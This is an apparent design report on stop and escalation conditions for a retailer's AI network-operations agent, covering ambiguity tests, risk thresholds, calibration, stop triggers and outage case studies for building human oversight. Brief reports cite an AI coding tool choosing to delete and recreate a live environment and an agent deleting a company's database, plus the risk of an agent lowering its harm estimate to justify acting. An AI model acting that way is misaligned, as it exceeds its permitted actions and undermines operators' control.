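The retailer's agent may reset a session or switch a link only when it has the evidence listed for that action. Often that evidence will be incomplete or conflicting, and the agent should then stop. An instruction to "stop if unsure" would not stop an agent that is confidently wrong. *Think Before You Act* (Bandara, Gore and colleagues, 2026) proposes that agents reason through written rules before each important action, then proceed, correct themselves or escalate. But the paper concedes that a model can answer the same question differently in different runs. Given the same readings, the retailer's agent might call an engineer one day and change the router the next. The stop conditions should therefore be tests that ordinary software can run on the evidence trace.

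### Five tests for ambiguity

The retailer treats the evidence as ambiguous if any of these tests is met (all values invented):

| Condition | Test |
|---|---|
| Required evidence is missing | A reading on the action's evidence list is unknown or too old, and one retry has not fixed it |
| Sources conflict | Two independent sources disagree about the same claim in two checks, 30 seconds apart |
| Two causes fit equally well | Two causes that need different actions match every required reading, and neither has been at least three times as common as the other in similar past cases |
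| No useful observation is left | Even if every remaining read-only check favoured one cause, the agent would not be sure enough to act |
| The budget is spent | The agent has used 25 tool calls, 8 rounds of planning or 5 minutes |

Bilal and colleagues list similar stop rules, including missing evidence, repeated contradictory observations, spent budgets and "non-diagnosable ambiguity". The tests for competing causes and useful observations are one way to check for the last of these.

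The agent needs to tell competing causes apart only if they call for different actions. If a damaged cable and a fault at the link provider both fit the readings from store 212, the agent can switch the store to its backup link without knowing which it is. If a failing router also fits, the agent has to stop, because switching links will not repair a router.

To run this test, the network team needs a list of causes and the readings it expects under each. Each cause has to be specific, since a vague one fits almost anything. *CloudIR-Bench* (2026) describes a model that had to explain why file uploads were failing. The model blamed a generic "backend service, API, or database" issue, when someone had changed the configuration of a load balancer. Its answer still scored well on automatic measures of word overlap. The retailer's agent should have to name one component and one fault, such as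 "main link at store 212, losing packets".

The test for missing evidence catches a common mistake. *Beyond Fault Localization* (Lu, Fang and colleagues, 2026) studied 5,000 recorded investigations by diagnosis agents. In one, the agent reached the service that had caused the failure but never looked at its metrics, then went back and blamed the service that showed the symptom. A rule that the agent must read every suspect's metrics before naming one would have stopped this investigation. Agents in the study also failed by misreading evidence, which such a rule cannot catch, and by relying on reasoning that no evidence supported.

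### Unclear requests

A request can be ambiguous even when the evidence is clear. Suppose an engineer writes, "Use the backup link at 212 during tomorrow's works." The engineer may mean all of the store's traffic or only its card payments. The agent could draft a change for either meaning, and both drafts could pass every safety check.

Bilal and colleagues turn this situation into a test. Let $S$ be the set of draft changes that pass the current checks. The agent must ask for clarification if

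$$\exists\, \Delta_1, \Delta_2 \in S \;\text{ and traffic } c \text{ from a source } s \text{ such that } \text{Path}_{\Delta_1}(s,c) \neq \text{Path}_{\Delta_2}(s,c).$$

The agent has to ask when two acceptable drafts would send some of the traffic along different paths. At store 212, for example, it has to ask about guest Wi-Fi traffic because the drafts route it differently. Bilal and colleagues want the agent to ask a few specific questions, record the answers and only then write the change, rather than pick a reasonable default.

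The test compares only the drafts that exist, so it can't find a conflict when the agent writes just one. The retailer could require two drafts from separate runs, but the agent may make the same assumption in both. For requests that often cause trouble, a short form with a field for "which traffic" is more reliable.

### Where a planner-executor loop stops

In a planner-executor loop, a model plans some tool calls, software carries them out, and the results feed into the next plan. Bilal and colleagues give pseudocode for such a loop with these steps:

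1. At the start of each round, the software checks the stop rules. If one applies, it escalates or rolls back.
2. The model writes a plan. If the plan breaks policy, the software escalates.
3. The software takes the tool calls in the plan one at a time. If the agent may not use a tool, the software denies the call and escalates.
4. It updates the budget counters. If any counter is over its limit, it stops and escalates.
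5. If the call would change something, it must pass the gate. If the gate refuses, the software rejects the change, proposes safe alternatives and escalates.
6. The software runs the tool, adds the result to the evidence trace and updates the list of possible causes.

The loop normally ends when the agent has resolved the incident, but Bilal and colleagues warn that it may never end. If the model returns an empty plan, there are no tool calls, so no budget counter moves and no new evidence arrives. The software returns to the first step and, because no stop rule applies, requests another plan, which may also be empty. A plan that repeats an old call can have the same effect if the call doesn't count towards any budget.

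The loop is guaranteed to end only if the counters never go down, every limit is finite, and reaching a limit triggers a stop. This is why the retailer counts rounds of planning as well as tool calls. It also needs a clock outside the loop, because a tool call that never returns would keep the software from reaching its next check.

Another gap is that the software checks the stop rules only between plans. If a plan contains six calls and the second reveals a conflict between sources, the other four can still run. The gate would check any of those calls that make changes, but it may not test for that conflict. The retailer should check its stop rules after every call. Bilal and colleagues offer the pseudocode as a standard to build towards, and none of the studies they reviewed had implemented it.

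### Setting the budgets

Some agents fail because they never stop. In *Executable Ground Truth*, C and Yashwanth gave six models five software incidents to investigate and repair. Three models that reason before answering solved all five. The other three solved one each and failed the rest mainly because they did not terminate. Five incidents is a small test, but with a budget, most of those failures would have ended in a call for help.

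Longer investigations are not necessarily better. On a benchmark of cloud incidents that Artificial Analysis (2026) developed with IBM, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview averaged 83 turns per task and scored 30%, while GPT-5.5 averaged 31 turns and scored about 46%. The scoring penalises extra suspects, which partly explains why long investigations did badly. Lu and colleagues similarly found that agents in failed investigations drifted towards unrelated services or kept repeating shallow queries.

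The retailer can base its limits on investigations that succeeded. If 95% of the agent's correct diagnoses took 18 tool calls or fewer (an invented figure), a limit of 25 will rarely interrupt a successful investigation. The limits should apply per fault rather than per run, so that the agent does not get a new allowance by restarting or opening another ticket. Smith and Pai's draft also limits how often the agent may consult its model, with a default of 20 queries an hour and a maximum of 60.

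### How sure the agent must be

The agent can rarely be certain, even with complete evidence. How sure it needs to be depends on what could be gained or lost.

Suppose store 212's main link seems to be losing packets, and a quarter of the store's card payments fail. An engineer would need 80 minutes to wake up, log in and repair the fault. Waiting therefore costs 20 store-minutes, where a store-minute is one minute in which one store can take no cards. If the link is at fault, switching to the backup saves all 20. But the readings also fit a failing router, which would crash during the switch and leave the store offline for the full 80 minutes. That outcome is 60 store-minutes worse than waiting. (All of these figures are invented.)

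Let $p$ be the probability that the switch is the right fix. Let $B$ be what a right fix saves and $H$ what a wrong one costs, both compared with waiting for a human. On average, acting is better than waiting if

$$pB - (1-p)H > 0, \quad \text{which means} \quad p > \frac{H}{B+H}.$$

With $B = 20$ and $H = 60$, the threshold is $60/80 = 0.75$. The ambiguity test uses a factor of three because the switch has to be three times as likely to be right as wrong.

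Now suppose the agent could fix the same fault by editing the route policy shared by all the stores, and a wrong edit could cut off 400 stores for 60 minutes. $B$ is still 20, but $H$ is 24,000, so the threshold is $24{,}000/24{,}020$, or about 0.9992. To show with 95% confidence that the agent is right that often, the team would need about 3,600 such edits in a row without a mistake. No team would collect that record on a live network. A flat ban is simpler, and the retailer uses one for critical services.

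$p$ is the probability that the fix works, which a correct diagnosis does not guarantee. Even if the main link is faulty, switching to the backup will fail if the backup is too slow for card payments. $H$ is an average over all the ways a fix can go wrong. If one wrong fix in 100 cut off every store for an hour and the rest lost 60 store-minutes each, $H$ would be about 299 and the threshold would rise from 0.75 to 0.94. The team can seldom tell whether such an accident happens once in 100 wrong fixes or once in 1,000, so it should make the accident impossible instead of estimating its probability.

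### When another check is worth making

Call the faulty link cause A and the failing router cause B. Suppose cause A has a probability of 0.6 and cause B accounts for the rest. Since 0.6 is below 0.75, the agent may not switch yet. It can, however, read the error counters on the port that connects the router to the tills, because a failing router would probably show errors there too. Suppose this check gives the right answer 90% of the time, whichever cause is true (an invented figure). Bayes' rule gives the new probability of cause A after each result:

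$$P(A \mid \text{result for A}) = \frac{0.6 \times 0.9}{0.6 \times 0.9 + 0.4 \times 0.1} = \frac{0.54}{0.58} \approx 0.93,$$

$$P(A \mid \text{result against A}) = \frac{0.6 \times 0.1}{0.6 \times 0.1 + 0.4 \times 0.9} = \frac{0.06}{0.42} \approx 0.14.$$

If the result favours cause A, the agent switches the store to its backup link. If it goes against cause A, the agent escalates.

The check is well worth making. Compared with waiting, switching without it would lose an average of 12 store-minutes, while checking first and switching only after a favourable result gains an average of $0.54 \times 20 - 0.04 \times 60 = 8.4$ store-minutes. A one-minute check loses a quarter of a store-minute, because a quarter of payments are failing while it runs.

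A weaker check might be too inaccurate to change the agent's decision. To move the probability from 0.6 to 0.75, a single check has to be right at least two thirds of the time. If the only check left is right 60% of the time, even a favourable result raises the probability to just 0.69. Under the test for useful observations, the agent should then escalate without running the check. Several weak checks can add up, but only if they are independent. Reading the same counter five times adds little evidence after the first reading.

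The same arithmetic rules out the edit to the shared route policy. Starting from a probability of 0.6, the agent would need four independent checks, each right 90% of the time and all favourable, to pass 0.9992, since three would leave it just short.

### Why the model's stated confidence is not enough

Asking the model how sure it is gives a reliable $p$ only if the model is calibrated, meaning that when it reports 90% confidence, it is right about 90% of the time.

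*ARGUS* (2026) reports that in a prototype of its system for diagnosing faults in cloud software, the model's confidence scores were uncalibrated and varied between runs of the same scenario. *ARGUS* replaced them with a label that software computes from the share of tool calls that succeeded and the number of other sources, such as runbooks and similar past incidents, that contributed to the diagnosis. The label is consistent, but it measures how well the investigation went, and an investigation in which every tool worked can still blame the wrong component.

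Overconfidence can make a useful agent harmful. Suppose the retailer's model reports 90% confidence in each of 100 cases but is right in only 70 (invented figures). Switching links would gain an average of 12 store-minutes per case if the model were right 90% of the time, but at 70% it would lose an average of 4.

*TriCalRAG* (2026) found that some models had an extreme bias towards one answer when deciding whether operational data were anomalous. Its main experiments used two fairly small open models, Qwen2.5-14B and Mistral-Small-22B, so the result may not apply to current large ones. A similar bias in the retailer's agent would lead it to interfere with healthy stores if it nearly always reported a fault, or to miss real outages if it nearly always reported none.

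A better source for $p$ is the record of similar cases. The team collects past faults in which the readings met the conditions for a switch and counts how often switching was the right fix. If it was right in 46 of 50 cases, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.81 to 0.97. The whole interval is above 0.75, so the agent may act. If it was right in 9 of only 10 cases, the rate is almost the same, but the interval starts at about 0.60, and the retailer should wait for more cases. (All counts are invented.) A gate can look up this figure from the readings alone, so the model can't raise it by writing a more persuasive report. If the model has to interpret any of the evidence, the team needs to measure the rate again whenever it replaces the model.

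A record of correct answers can mislead because some of them are partly luck, which may not carry over to new faults. *Cloud-OpsBench* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models on two cloud applications and found that GPT-5 named the correct cause without gathering all the evidence to confirm it in 33.1% of cases on one and 29.4% on the other. In software repair, a study cited in *DataTrace* (2026) found that between 0.5% and 23.2% of successful repairs, depending on the model, came from chaotic or unverified work.

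Hindsight can also make ambiguous evidence look conclusive. *How Far Can Root Cause Analysis Go on Real-World Telemetry Data?* used an agent that already knew the correct cause to look for a chain of evidence leading to it. That agent can build a chain that the evidence alone would never have singled out, so the method undercounts ambiguous cases. An engineer who reviews an operations agent's stops the next morning also knows the cause, and may therefore decide that the stops were too cautious. A colleague who sees only the evidence the agent had can judge them more fairly.

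### When nothing is wrong

Every list of possible causes should include "there is no fault." As an invented example, suppose the retailer's monitoring is right in 99% of checks, and one check in 1,000 coincides with a real fault. Out of 100,000 checks, it will report 99 of the 100 real faults and 999 that do not exist, so only about 9% of its alerts are real. An agent that treats each alert as proof of a fault will spend most of its time trying to fix stores that have nothing wrong with them.

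Diagnosis benchmarks rarely show whether an agent would make this mistake. OpenRCA, for example, gives the agent a 30-minute period in which something did fail, so "nothing is wrong" is never the right answer. The system tested in *How Far Can Root Cause Analysis Go on Real-World Telemetry Data?* was even told how many causes to find. Such tests also don't show whether an agent would ask about an unclear request, because the question is always clear. There are few published figures for either failure in operations agents. Bilal and colleagues propose measuring unnecessary actions by replaying an incident without the action and comparing the outcomes. Until such measurements exist, the retailer needs its own figures. It can start by giving its agent records from ordinary nights and counting how many changes the agent requests.

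### How often agents find the cause

Diagnosis scores have risen a lot since early 2025, but they vary so much between benchmarks that none can serve as $p$. In January 2025, the best entry on Microsoft's *OpenRCA* (2025) leaderboard used Claude 3.5 Sonnet and solved 11.34% of cases. LLM Stats' *OpenRCA* leaderboard now has only one model, Claude Opus 4.6, at 34.9%. EviRCA, which filters the data before a model examines it, reached 43.9%. RCAFlow scored between 34% and 47% on the benchmark's three datasets.

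*OpenRCA 2.0* (Fang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) labels the path from cause to symptom, which was possible because researchers had injected the faults. Other benchmarks use different tasks and scoring, and the highest scores come from *RCA Bench*, which the monitoring vendor Edge Delta runs.

| Benchmark | What the agent must find | Recent results |
|---|---|---|
| OpenRCA | The component, the reason or the time of the fault, or a combination | 34.9% for Claude Opus 4.6; 43.9% for EviRCA |
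| OpenRCA 2.0 | The service, and the path to the symptom | 76.0% for the service; 61.5% with a verified path |
| ITBench-AA, from Artificial Analysis and IBM | The components behind a cloud incident | 47% for Claude Opus 4.7; about 46% for GPT-5.5 |
| Cloud-OpsBench | The root cause in two cloud applications | Up to 78% and 68% |
| RCA Bench, from Edge Delta | The root cause, using a shell | 100% for GPT-6 Astra; 97.2% for Claude Fable 5.1 |

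The same model can look mediocre or excellent depending on the benchmark. GPT-5.5 scored about 46% on ITBench-AA and 91.7% on RCA Bench. The newest models have near-perfect scores on RCA Bench, so they can now diagnose at least some kinds of problems well. But the retailer can't infer from a perfect score there how often an agent will be right about a store router, and the benchmark has far fewer than the 3,600 cases needed to support a threshold of 0.9992.

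A single score can also hide large differences within one benchmark. *What a Pooled Leaderboard Does Not Say* (Hu, Liu and Fu, 2026) audits 16 diagnosis methods and points out that a method's lead in the combined ranking does not show which systems it is better on. Low scores aren't always the agent's fault. Traversal's *OpenRCA Isn’t Root Cause Analysis*, a vendor's critique, argues that the benchmark has gaps in the evidence needed to identify a cause. An agent would be right to stop in such a case, but OpenRCA would give it no credit.

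More capable models may not remove every kind of error. Yun, Lee and their colleagues tested five models on all of OpenRCA, for a total of 1,675 runs, and sorted the failures into 12 types. The most common types persisted from weaker to stronger models, and changing the prompts did not resolve them. The retailer should therefore keep the tests for ambiguity when it upgrades its model.

### Whether written procedures help

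A good procedure could reduce how often the agent has to stop. The strongest evidence comes from Flow-of-Action, in which the share of faults located rose from 35.50% to 64.01% with written procedures. The procedures may not account for the whole gain, because Bilal and colleagues report that Flow-of-Action also divides the work among several agents, one of which decides when to stop.

*How Far Can Root Cause Analysis Go on Real-World Telemetry Data?* tested the steps an agent follows separately from its knowledge of the system. Given the same evidence, the agent solved 11 of 78 cases with a fixed five-step procedure and 22 without it. The difference could be chance, because it was not statistically significant after correction for the number of comparisons. Most of the apparent harm came from one instruction, which favoured the anomaly that began earliest. Deleting only that instruction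 let the agent solve 8 more cases.

Knowledge about the particular system helped more clearly. Adding rules for telling faults apart, which software had extracted from past errors on a similar system, raised the share of solved cases from 14.1% to 35.9%. Rules that people had written with an AI assistant raised it to 24.4%. RCAFlow also depended on such knowledge, and its scores fell to between 10% and 16% without its knowledge base.

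These results are compatible if Flow-of-Action's procedures helped mainly by specifying which checks matter for which faults. For the retailer, an instruction such as "if the port to the tills also shows errors, suspect the router" would probably help more than a general instruction to list the suspects and then reflect. The team should test each instruction separately, since one bad instruction can cancel the benefit of the rest.

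### Taking no action by default

Smith and Pai require the agent to take no action and escalate when it is uncertain whether an action will improve or degrade the service. They reason that a missed repair generally does less harm than a wrong one. They also want the model's instructions to include this rule, and they treat an answer the software cannot read as a recommendation to call a human.

They argue that the threshold for $p$ has to be above 0.5 because $H$ is usually larger than $B$. The rule can also be read more strictly, so that an agent with a probability of 0.93 is still uncertain and has to wait, even though switching would save store 212 an average of about 14 store-minutes. The obvious objection is that waiting also does harm, which grows the longer the engineer takes.

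The length of the wait matters less than this suggests. Suppose a share $d$ of a store's payments is failing and an engineer needs $T$ minutes to repair the fault. A right fix saves $dT$ store-minutes. If a wrong fix takes the store offline until the engineer finishes, it costs another $(1-d)T$. The threshold is then

$$\frac{(1-d)T}{dT + (1-d)T} = 1 - d.$$

The engineer's response time, $T$, cancels out because a slow response prolongs the agent's mistakes as much as the original fault. Under these assumptions, a thinly staffed night shift doesn't justify letting the agent act on weaker evidence. The confidence the agent needs depends on the share of payments already failing. It has to be 95% sure if 5% are failing, but only 75% sure if 25% are, as at store 212.

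If every payment is already failing, the threshold is zero, because a wrong change can't make any more fail. In practice it is a little higher, because a wrong change can delay the repair. One that adds 20 minutes to an 80-minute repair raises the threshold to 0.2. The retailer lets the agent reset a session on its own once a store's tills have stopped checking in, largely because waiting for near-certainty would be a mistake. Smith and Pai's rule and the threshold can agree in this case, because an agent can be unsure of the cause and still be confident that a reset will not make things worse.

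The threshold also depends on whether the agent can undo a mistake. If a wrong switch only put store 212 on a poor backup link, and the agent could move it back with a total loss of 2 store-minutes, the threshold would fall from 0.75 to 0.09. When an agent keeps stopping at the same kind of fault, the team may gain more from a reliable way to undo the action than from a more accurate diagnosis.

Inaction is still the right default when the team cannot estimate $p$ or bound $H$, which is the case for most actions when an agent is new. The retailer therefore starts from no action and writes each exception into the job description, with a threshold that the approvers have agreed on. The agent does not estimate $B$ or $H$ during an incident, because it could lower its estimate of the harm until the threshold allowed the repair it was trying to finish.

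## Writing stop conditions for critical services and unstable networks

For critical services and unstable networks, the retailer wants the agent to stop no matter how sure it is, whereas the stop conditions for ambiguous evidence let it act once it is sure enough. When a wrong change could cut off every store, the agent would need to be more reliable than the team could ever measure.

A model's confidence is also a poor guide in a large outage. Michael, BenShushan and Bien (2026), in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, found that models are most overconfident on difficult tests and underconfident on easy ones. Large outages are difficult, and they are also too rare to affect an average much. The usual measure of calibration sorts $n$ answers into groups by stated confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy:

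$$\text{ECE} = \sum_m \frac{n_m}{n}\,\lvert \text{accuracy}_m - \text{confidence}_m \rvert,$$

where $n_m$ is the number of answers in group $m$. As *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) points out, a model that always reports its average success rate is perfectly calibrated. Suppose the retailer's agent reports 98% confidence in each of 1,000 diagnoses. It is right about 970 of 980 routine faults and 10 of 20 large outages (invented figures). Its overall accuracy is 98%, so the measured error is zero, although in the outages it does no better than a coin toss.

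Dai, Yan and colleagues (2026) therefore keep risk separate from the chance of success in *Safe Remediation as Risk-Constrained Intervention Decision in Microservice Systems*. In their example, restarting a database and clearing a cache both have a 70% chance of working, but the restart could affect far more of the system and is much harder to undo. Their software scores each action's blast radius (how much of the system it could affect), reversibility and uncertainty, and rejects the action if any score exceeds its limit. On a test system with 41 services, the rate of failed or harmful repairs was 21.4% for a language model without these limits and 11.2% for the full design, which also passed 36.5% of decisions to a human. A rate of 11.2% is still far too high for a service that every till needs, so the retailer uses flat refusals for critical services.

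### Six triggers

Ordinary software has to be able to run each test without asking the model (all values invented):

| Trigger | Checkable wording |
|---|---|
| A critical service is in the blast radius | If the action's target failed now, the dependency map shows that a critical service would fail too |
| Many sites fail at once | Three or more stores have lost card payments within 10 minutes |
| A human-led major incident is open | The incident system shows an open major incident involving the network, payments, DNS or logins |
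| A change freeze applies | The change calendar shows a freeze, and its entry does not exempt store repairs |
| An earlier fix failed | A session reset or link switch has failed to clear this fault, or any change has made a reading worse |
| Monitoring is lost | A source needed to verify the action has been silent for 2 minutes, or fewer than 95% of stores are reporting |

None of these tests requires proof that the agent is wrong. *The Law of Stop* (2026), a legal study of how people halt AI systems, warns that such proof may become scarcer as the stakes rise.

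The word "now" matters in the blast-radius test because the effect of a failed reset depends on what is already down. The retailer rates the loss of card payments in ten or more stores as critical. If nine stores have already lost payments that morning, a failed reset at a tenth would make the outage critical, even though that store's router is ordinary.

The team can choose the number of stores by working out how often unrelated faults would coincide. Suppose the 400 stores have four unrelated connection faults a day between them (an invented figure). The expected number in any ten minutes is $\lambda = 4 \times 10/1440 \approx 0.028$. After one fault, the chance that at least two more follow within ten minutes is

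$$1 - e^{-\lambda}(1+\lambda) \approx 0.0004.$$

At four faults a day, that coincidence occurs about once every 22 months. A threshold of two stores would trigger the stop about every nine days, and engineers would soon learn to ignore it.

The agent stops during a major incident because engineers are already changing the network and need to know that any new symptom comes from the fault or their own work. The freeze test needs an exemption for the planned Christmas freeze, because the agent's domain lets it repair stores then. But an engineer who calls an emergency freeze usually wants everything to stop.

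Once a fix has failed and the agent has escalated it, Smith and Pai bar the agent from trying that repair again until a human re-enables it or the fault clears and then recurs. The second exception is too permissive for a store network, because a link that fails and recovers every few minutes could let the agent keep trying the same repair all night. The retailer requires an engineer to lift the stop.

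### Convergence events

When a link or router fails, the routers around it exchange updates and recalculate their routes until those routes are consistent, a process called convergence. During convergence, a store may be unreachable one moment and reachable the next. If the agent changes a route then, the routers have to recalculate again. Smith and Pai therefore forbid repairs during convergence, because a repair could interfere with the network's recovery and make the instability worse.

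Their test is a count. A convergence event is under way if two or more critical anomalies appear in the same collection cycle, meaning one round of readings. Only certain measurements count:

- routing sessions and router-to-router connections that go up or down;
- a rise in the number of route recalculations;
- a burst of updates to the tables that routers use to forward traffic;
- changes in the rapid tests by which a router checks that its neighbour still answers.

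During the event, the agent keeps monitoring, recording and alerting, and it calls a human. Operators may change the list and the threshold.

The anomaly count has some weaknesses at the retailer. One broken store link can end a routing session and fail the rapid neighbour test in the same cycle. The agent would count two anomalies and stop, even though it is there to repair that fault. With a 60-second cycle, two sessions that drop ten seconds apart have a one-in-six chance of falling into different cycles and not being counted together. An agent that sees only its own router may count one anomaly while hundreds of other routers each have one too. The draft also does not specify how long the network must be calm before repairs can resume.

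The retailer's version is "critical anomalies on two or more separate links, anywhere in the network, within any 60 seconds; the stop lasts until five minutes pass without another". If the network had four unrelated faults a day, this condition would trigger by chance about once every three months.

### When the agent's own parts fail

Smith and Pai also reduce the agent's autonomy when one of its own components stops working:

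| Level | What has failed | What the agent may still do |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing | Everything its rules allow, including repairs |
| 1 | Its connection to the AI model | Monitor, detect faults and raise alerts |
| 2 | Its means of notifying people | Monitor, detect faults and log them |
| 3 | Storage for the audit trail | Keep a local log |
| 4 | Collection of readings from the device | Shut down safely |

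The agent may make repairs only at level 0. It cannot reason about a fault without the model, and nobody can follow what it does without notifications or storage. If it cannot reach a human through any channel, it may only monitor.

At level 2, the agent is supposed to escalate but can't. To cover this, the retailer has the agent send a signal every minute to a separate system, which pages an engineer when the signal stops. A bigger limitation is that one outage can disable several of these components together. If DNS fails, the agent may lose the model, the ticket system and the pager at the same moment as the stores lose payments. The retailer therefore can't count on the agent when deciding how many engineers to have on call for its worst outages.

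### How ordinary automation spread two outages

In both of these outages, automation kept making changes when it should have stopped, though neither involved an AI model. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* describes the first, which began late on 19 October 2025. DynamoDB is a database that many other AWS services depend on.

1. A program regularly wrote plans that listed the network addresses for the database's name. Three copies of a second program applied these plans independently.
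2. One copy checked that its plan was newer than the plan in force, and then ran into long delays.
3. Another copy applied a much newer plan and began to delete old ones.
4. The slow copy, relying on its outdated check, overwrote the new plan with its old one. The clean-up then deleted that old plan, which left the database's name with no addresses.
5. The automation could not repair the empty record. Engineers restored it by hand, about two and a half hours after the failure.

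The critical-service trigger would have applied because DNS is critical, but it would have stopped the automation from doing any of its work. AWS needs software to maintain hundreds of thousands of these DNS records. Repeating the check immediately before each write would have helped more, and the retailer asks its agent to repeat its readings in the same way.

The triggers fit a later stage of the outage better. In the morning, working servers began to fail health checks because their network settings had not fully arrived. Automatic failover, which moves traffic away from equipment that seems to have failed, then took healthy capacity out of service. Monitoring systems detected the problem at 6:52, and engineers switched off the automatic failover at 9:36, which ended the connection errors. Two triggers would have applied, because many servers were failing health checks at once and engineers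 had been working on a major incident since the night before. Either would probably have helped, since the engineers fixed the errors by stopping the automation, but some servers that really were broken would have stayed in use. AWS has since announced a limit on how much capacity a load balancer can remove in this way.

*Cloudflare outage on February 20, 2026* (Tuber and Trumic, 2026) describes a simpler case. Cloudflare carries traffic for blocks of internet addresses that its customers own. A new clean-up task was supposed to fetch only the blocks awaiting deletion, but it left a value blank in its request and received the full list. It withdrew about 1,100 blocks, a quarter of the total, in 50 minutes before an engineer shut it down at 18:46.

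Cloudflare had declared an incident at 18:18. If the task had paused then, about 600 of the 1,100 blocks would have stayed online, assuming withdrawals ran at a steady 22 a minute. A trigger based on the number of failures could have paused the task even earlier, because it does not depend on a person noticing the problem. Cloudflare plans a circuit breaker of this kind for changes that happen "too fast or too broadly".

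### What stopping means

Shutting down the Cloudflare task did not restore service. Some customers had lost only their routes and could turn them back on without help. Others had also lost some or all of the settings that linked their addresses to Cloudflare's products, and the last of them waited more than four hours for service to return. The job description therefore has to specify what the agent does with work it has already begun.

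*ForesightSafety-SAGE* (2026), a framework for testing agents, gives a checkable definition of stopping. After a stop signal, the agent may observe, hold, cancel queued work, save its progress, report and ask permission to resume. It fails the test if it runs a queued operation before stopping, acknowledges the signal but keeps working, or resumes without clearance.

A stop that comes before an action cancels the request for that action. For example, if the agent requested a link switch at 3:00 and an engineer lifts the stop at 3:40, the old request must not run, because the evidence for it is out of date.

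In the middle of an action, the agent has three options:

- **Finish** if the halfway state is worse than either end. Suppose the tool for switching links sends two commands, one that lowers the main link's priority and one that raises the backup's. A stop between them could leave the store with no usable route. The tool should treat the pair as a unit, so that no stop can separate them.
- **Undo** if the agent's own change is making things worse, the earlier state is on record and nobody else has altered the setting since.
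- **Hold** in all other cases, and whenever a person has ordered the stop. The engineer may be about to change the same router, and an unexpected undo would get in the way.

The store's state can still change while the agent is holding. After a link switch, the router's two-minute automatic undo may still be counting down. The agent has to mention that timer in its report, because the store may change links while an engineer is working on it.

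After an action, the agent keeps checking the result. Smith and Pai want it to roll back automatically if readings get worse, even at warning level. But they ban repairs during convergence events, and they define a repair as any change the agent makes in response to an anomaly, which seems to include a rollback. The draft does not settle which rule takes precedence. At the retailer, the agent may undo its own last change to one store during such an event, unless a person has ordered the stop.

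### Why the agent keeps reading

Most stop conditions should end only the agent's authority to make changes. *How We Learned to Trust an AI Agent to Triage Production Incidents* (Somarouthu, 2026) describes an agent at Amazon that investigates alarms with read-only access to the company's cloud accounts. Less than 14 minutes after an alarm went off at 2:33 on a Sunday morning, the agent had posted a diagnosis, the alternatives it had ruled out and a recommended next step, so the engineer on call only had to decide what to do. The agent only read data in 96.9% of its tool calls, so a ban on changes would leave most of its work unaffected.

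Engineers should still treat the suspected cause with care. In the talk *Can Claude Fix Itself?*, Anthropic reliability engineer Palcuie (2026) describes models as superhuman at observing logs and traces but prone to mistaking correlation for causation. The retailer's agent reports its readings separately from its explanation of them.

Checking a system's state can also make an outage worse. In the outage that AWS described, health checks that kept alternating between pass and fail overloaded the checking system, and the resulting delays triggered more failovers. During a convergence event, the retailer's agent uses readings that the monitoring system has already collected and queries each router at most once a minute (an invented limit).

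Smith and Pai provide separate controls for pausing repairs and shutting the agent down completely. Engineers need the shutdown if they suspect someone has taken control of the agent, since it could then leak whatever it reads.

### Outages involving AI agents

No operator seems to have published an account of a 2026 outage caused by an AI operations agent. *The 10 Biggest Cloud Outages Of 2026* (Haranas, 2026) attributes the year's major incidents mainly to software bugs, hardware limits and cooling problems. PocketOS did lose its database to an AI agent, but that was a coding agent.

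The closest case is from December 2025. The Financial Times reported, according to The Decoder, that engineers had let Amazon's coding tool Kiro change a live system, and that the tool chose to "delete and recreate the environment", causing a 13-hour interruption. Amazon disputes this account. It blames misconfigured access controls, says the event affected one cost-reporting service in one region, and has since made peer review mandatory for production access. Both explanations could be true, because a tool can choose a destructive step that its access should not have allowed. The newspaper also reported a second incident, which an AWS spokesperson told GeekWire had happened elsewhere in Amazon. Cost reporting is hardly a critical service, so the triggers for critical services would not have helped in the December case, but a list of approved actions that excluded deletion would have.

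Hochstein (2026), in *Wild AI-related reliability incidents are coming*, expects a worse kind of incident, in which agents try to repair a complex fault, fail and aggravate it before people join. Those people then have to understand both the original fault and everything the agents did, perhaps while the agents are still making changes. This is a prediction, but stop conditions for a failed fix and an open major incident take little effort to add and protect against it.

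### The case for speed

The best argument against all these stops is that they hold the agent back when delay does the most harm. Boris Tane, whom Hochstein quotes, wants agents to respond first and to call people only for something new. Malik (2026) reports in *Autonomous Incident Resolution at Hyperscale* that agents on a major cloud provider's network resolve over 90% of well-understood faults without human help, in minutes instead of hours. Wu (2026) argues in *Problem Statement for Observability, Intervention and Control (I&C) in Multi-Agent Autonomous Networks* that constantly escalating to humans is usually impractical, because agents produce too much data too quickly. Even the threshold formula seems to support acting, since an agent needs less certainty when more payments are already failing.

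But Malik's results come from agents that have similar stops. Software blocks any action whose blast radius exceeds a limit and passes it to a human, and an agent that fails too often at one kind of fault automatically loses authority to handle that kind. The results support fast repair of familiar, contained faults. Wu also describes the methods for interrupting network agents and undoing their work as highly immature, which is a reason to limit what the agents may change.

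The formula doesn't help much either. If 30 of 400 stores are down, 7.5% of payments are failing, so the agent needs a 92.5% chance of being right before it makes a change that could take down the other stores. Showing that with 95% confidence would take 39 correct decisions in a row, or 39 years if such an outage happened once a year (an invented rate).

A better answer is to approve a few narrow emergency actions in advance. The retailer could let its agent trigger a failover that moves all card payments from one data centre to the other. The payment team's own software would carry out the move, under these conditions (all values invented):

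- test payments through the first data centre fail from at least ten stores in three regions;
- test payments through the second succeed from the same stores;
- the second has room for the full load;
- nobody has maintenance or a major incident open at either;
- no failover has happened in the last 24 hours.

The three approvers have to sign this as an explicit exception to the critical-service and many-sites triggers, and to the one-store limit on risk. A gate checks the conditions and the agent cannot declare them met, so the exception does not give the agent an emergency category. The conditions are precise enough that an ordinary script could start the failover just as well, and the retailer should probably use one.

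Failover doesn't help if both data centres depend on the component that failed, such as DNS. It can also do harm if the remaining capacity is too small or the health signal is false, as happened with AWS's load balancers. The second site's data has to be up to date. In the DynamoDB outage, customers with copies of their data in other regions could still use those copies, but they lagged behind. If the retailer's second data centre has not yet received a record of a payment, a customer who tries again may pay twice. No one can approve a response in advance to a fault that no one has imagined, so in those outages the retailer has to wait for an engineer.

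### Thirty stores at once

In this invented example, card payments begin to fail at 12:10 on a Saturday, and 30 stores are affected within four minutes. Every store meets the conditions for a session reset, because traffic over its main link reaches neither data centre but its backup link passes its test. Under the shared ledger, the copies of the agent would take turns, with one reset every ten minutes, so the last store would wait nearly five hours.

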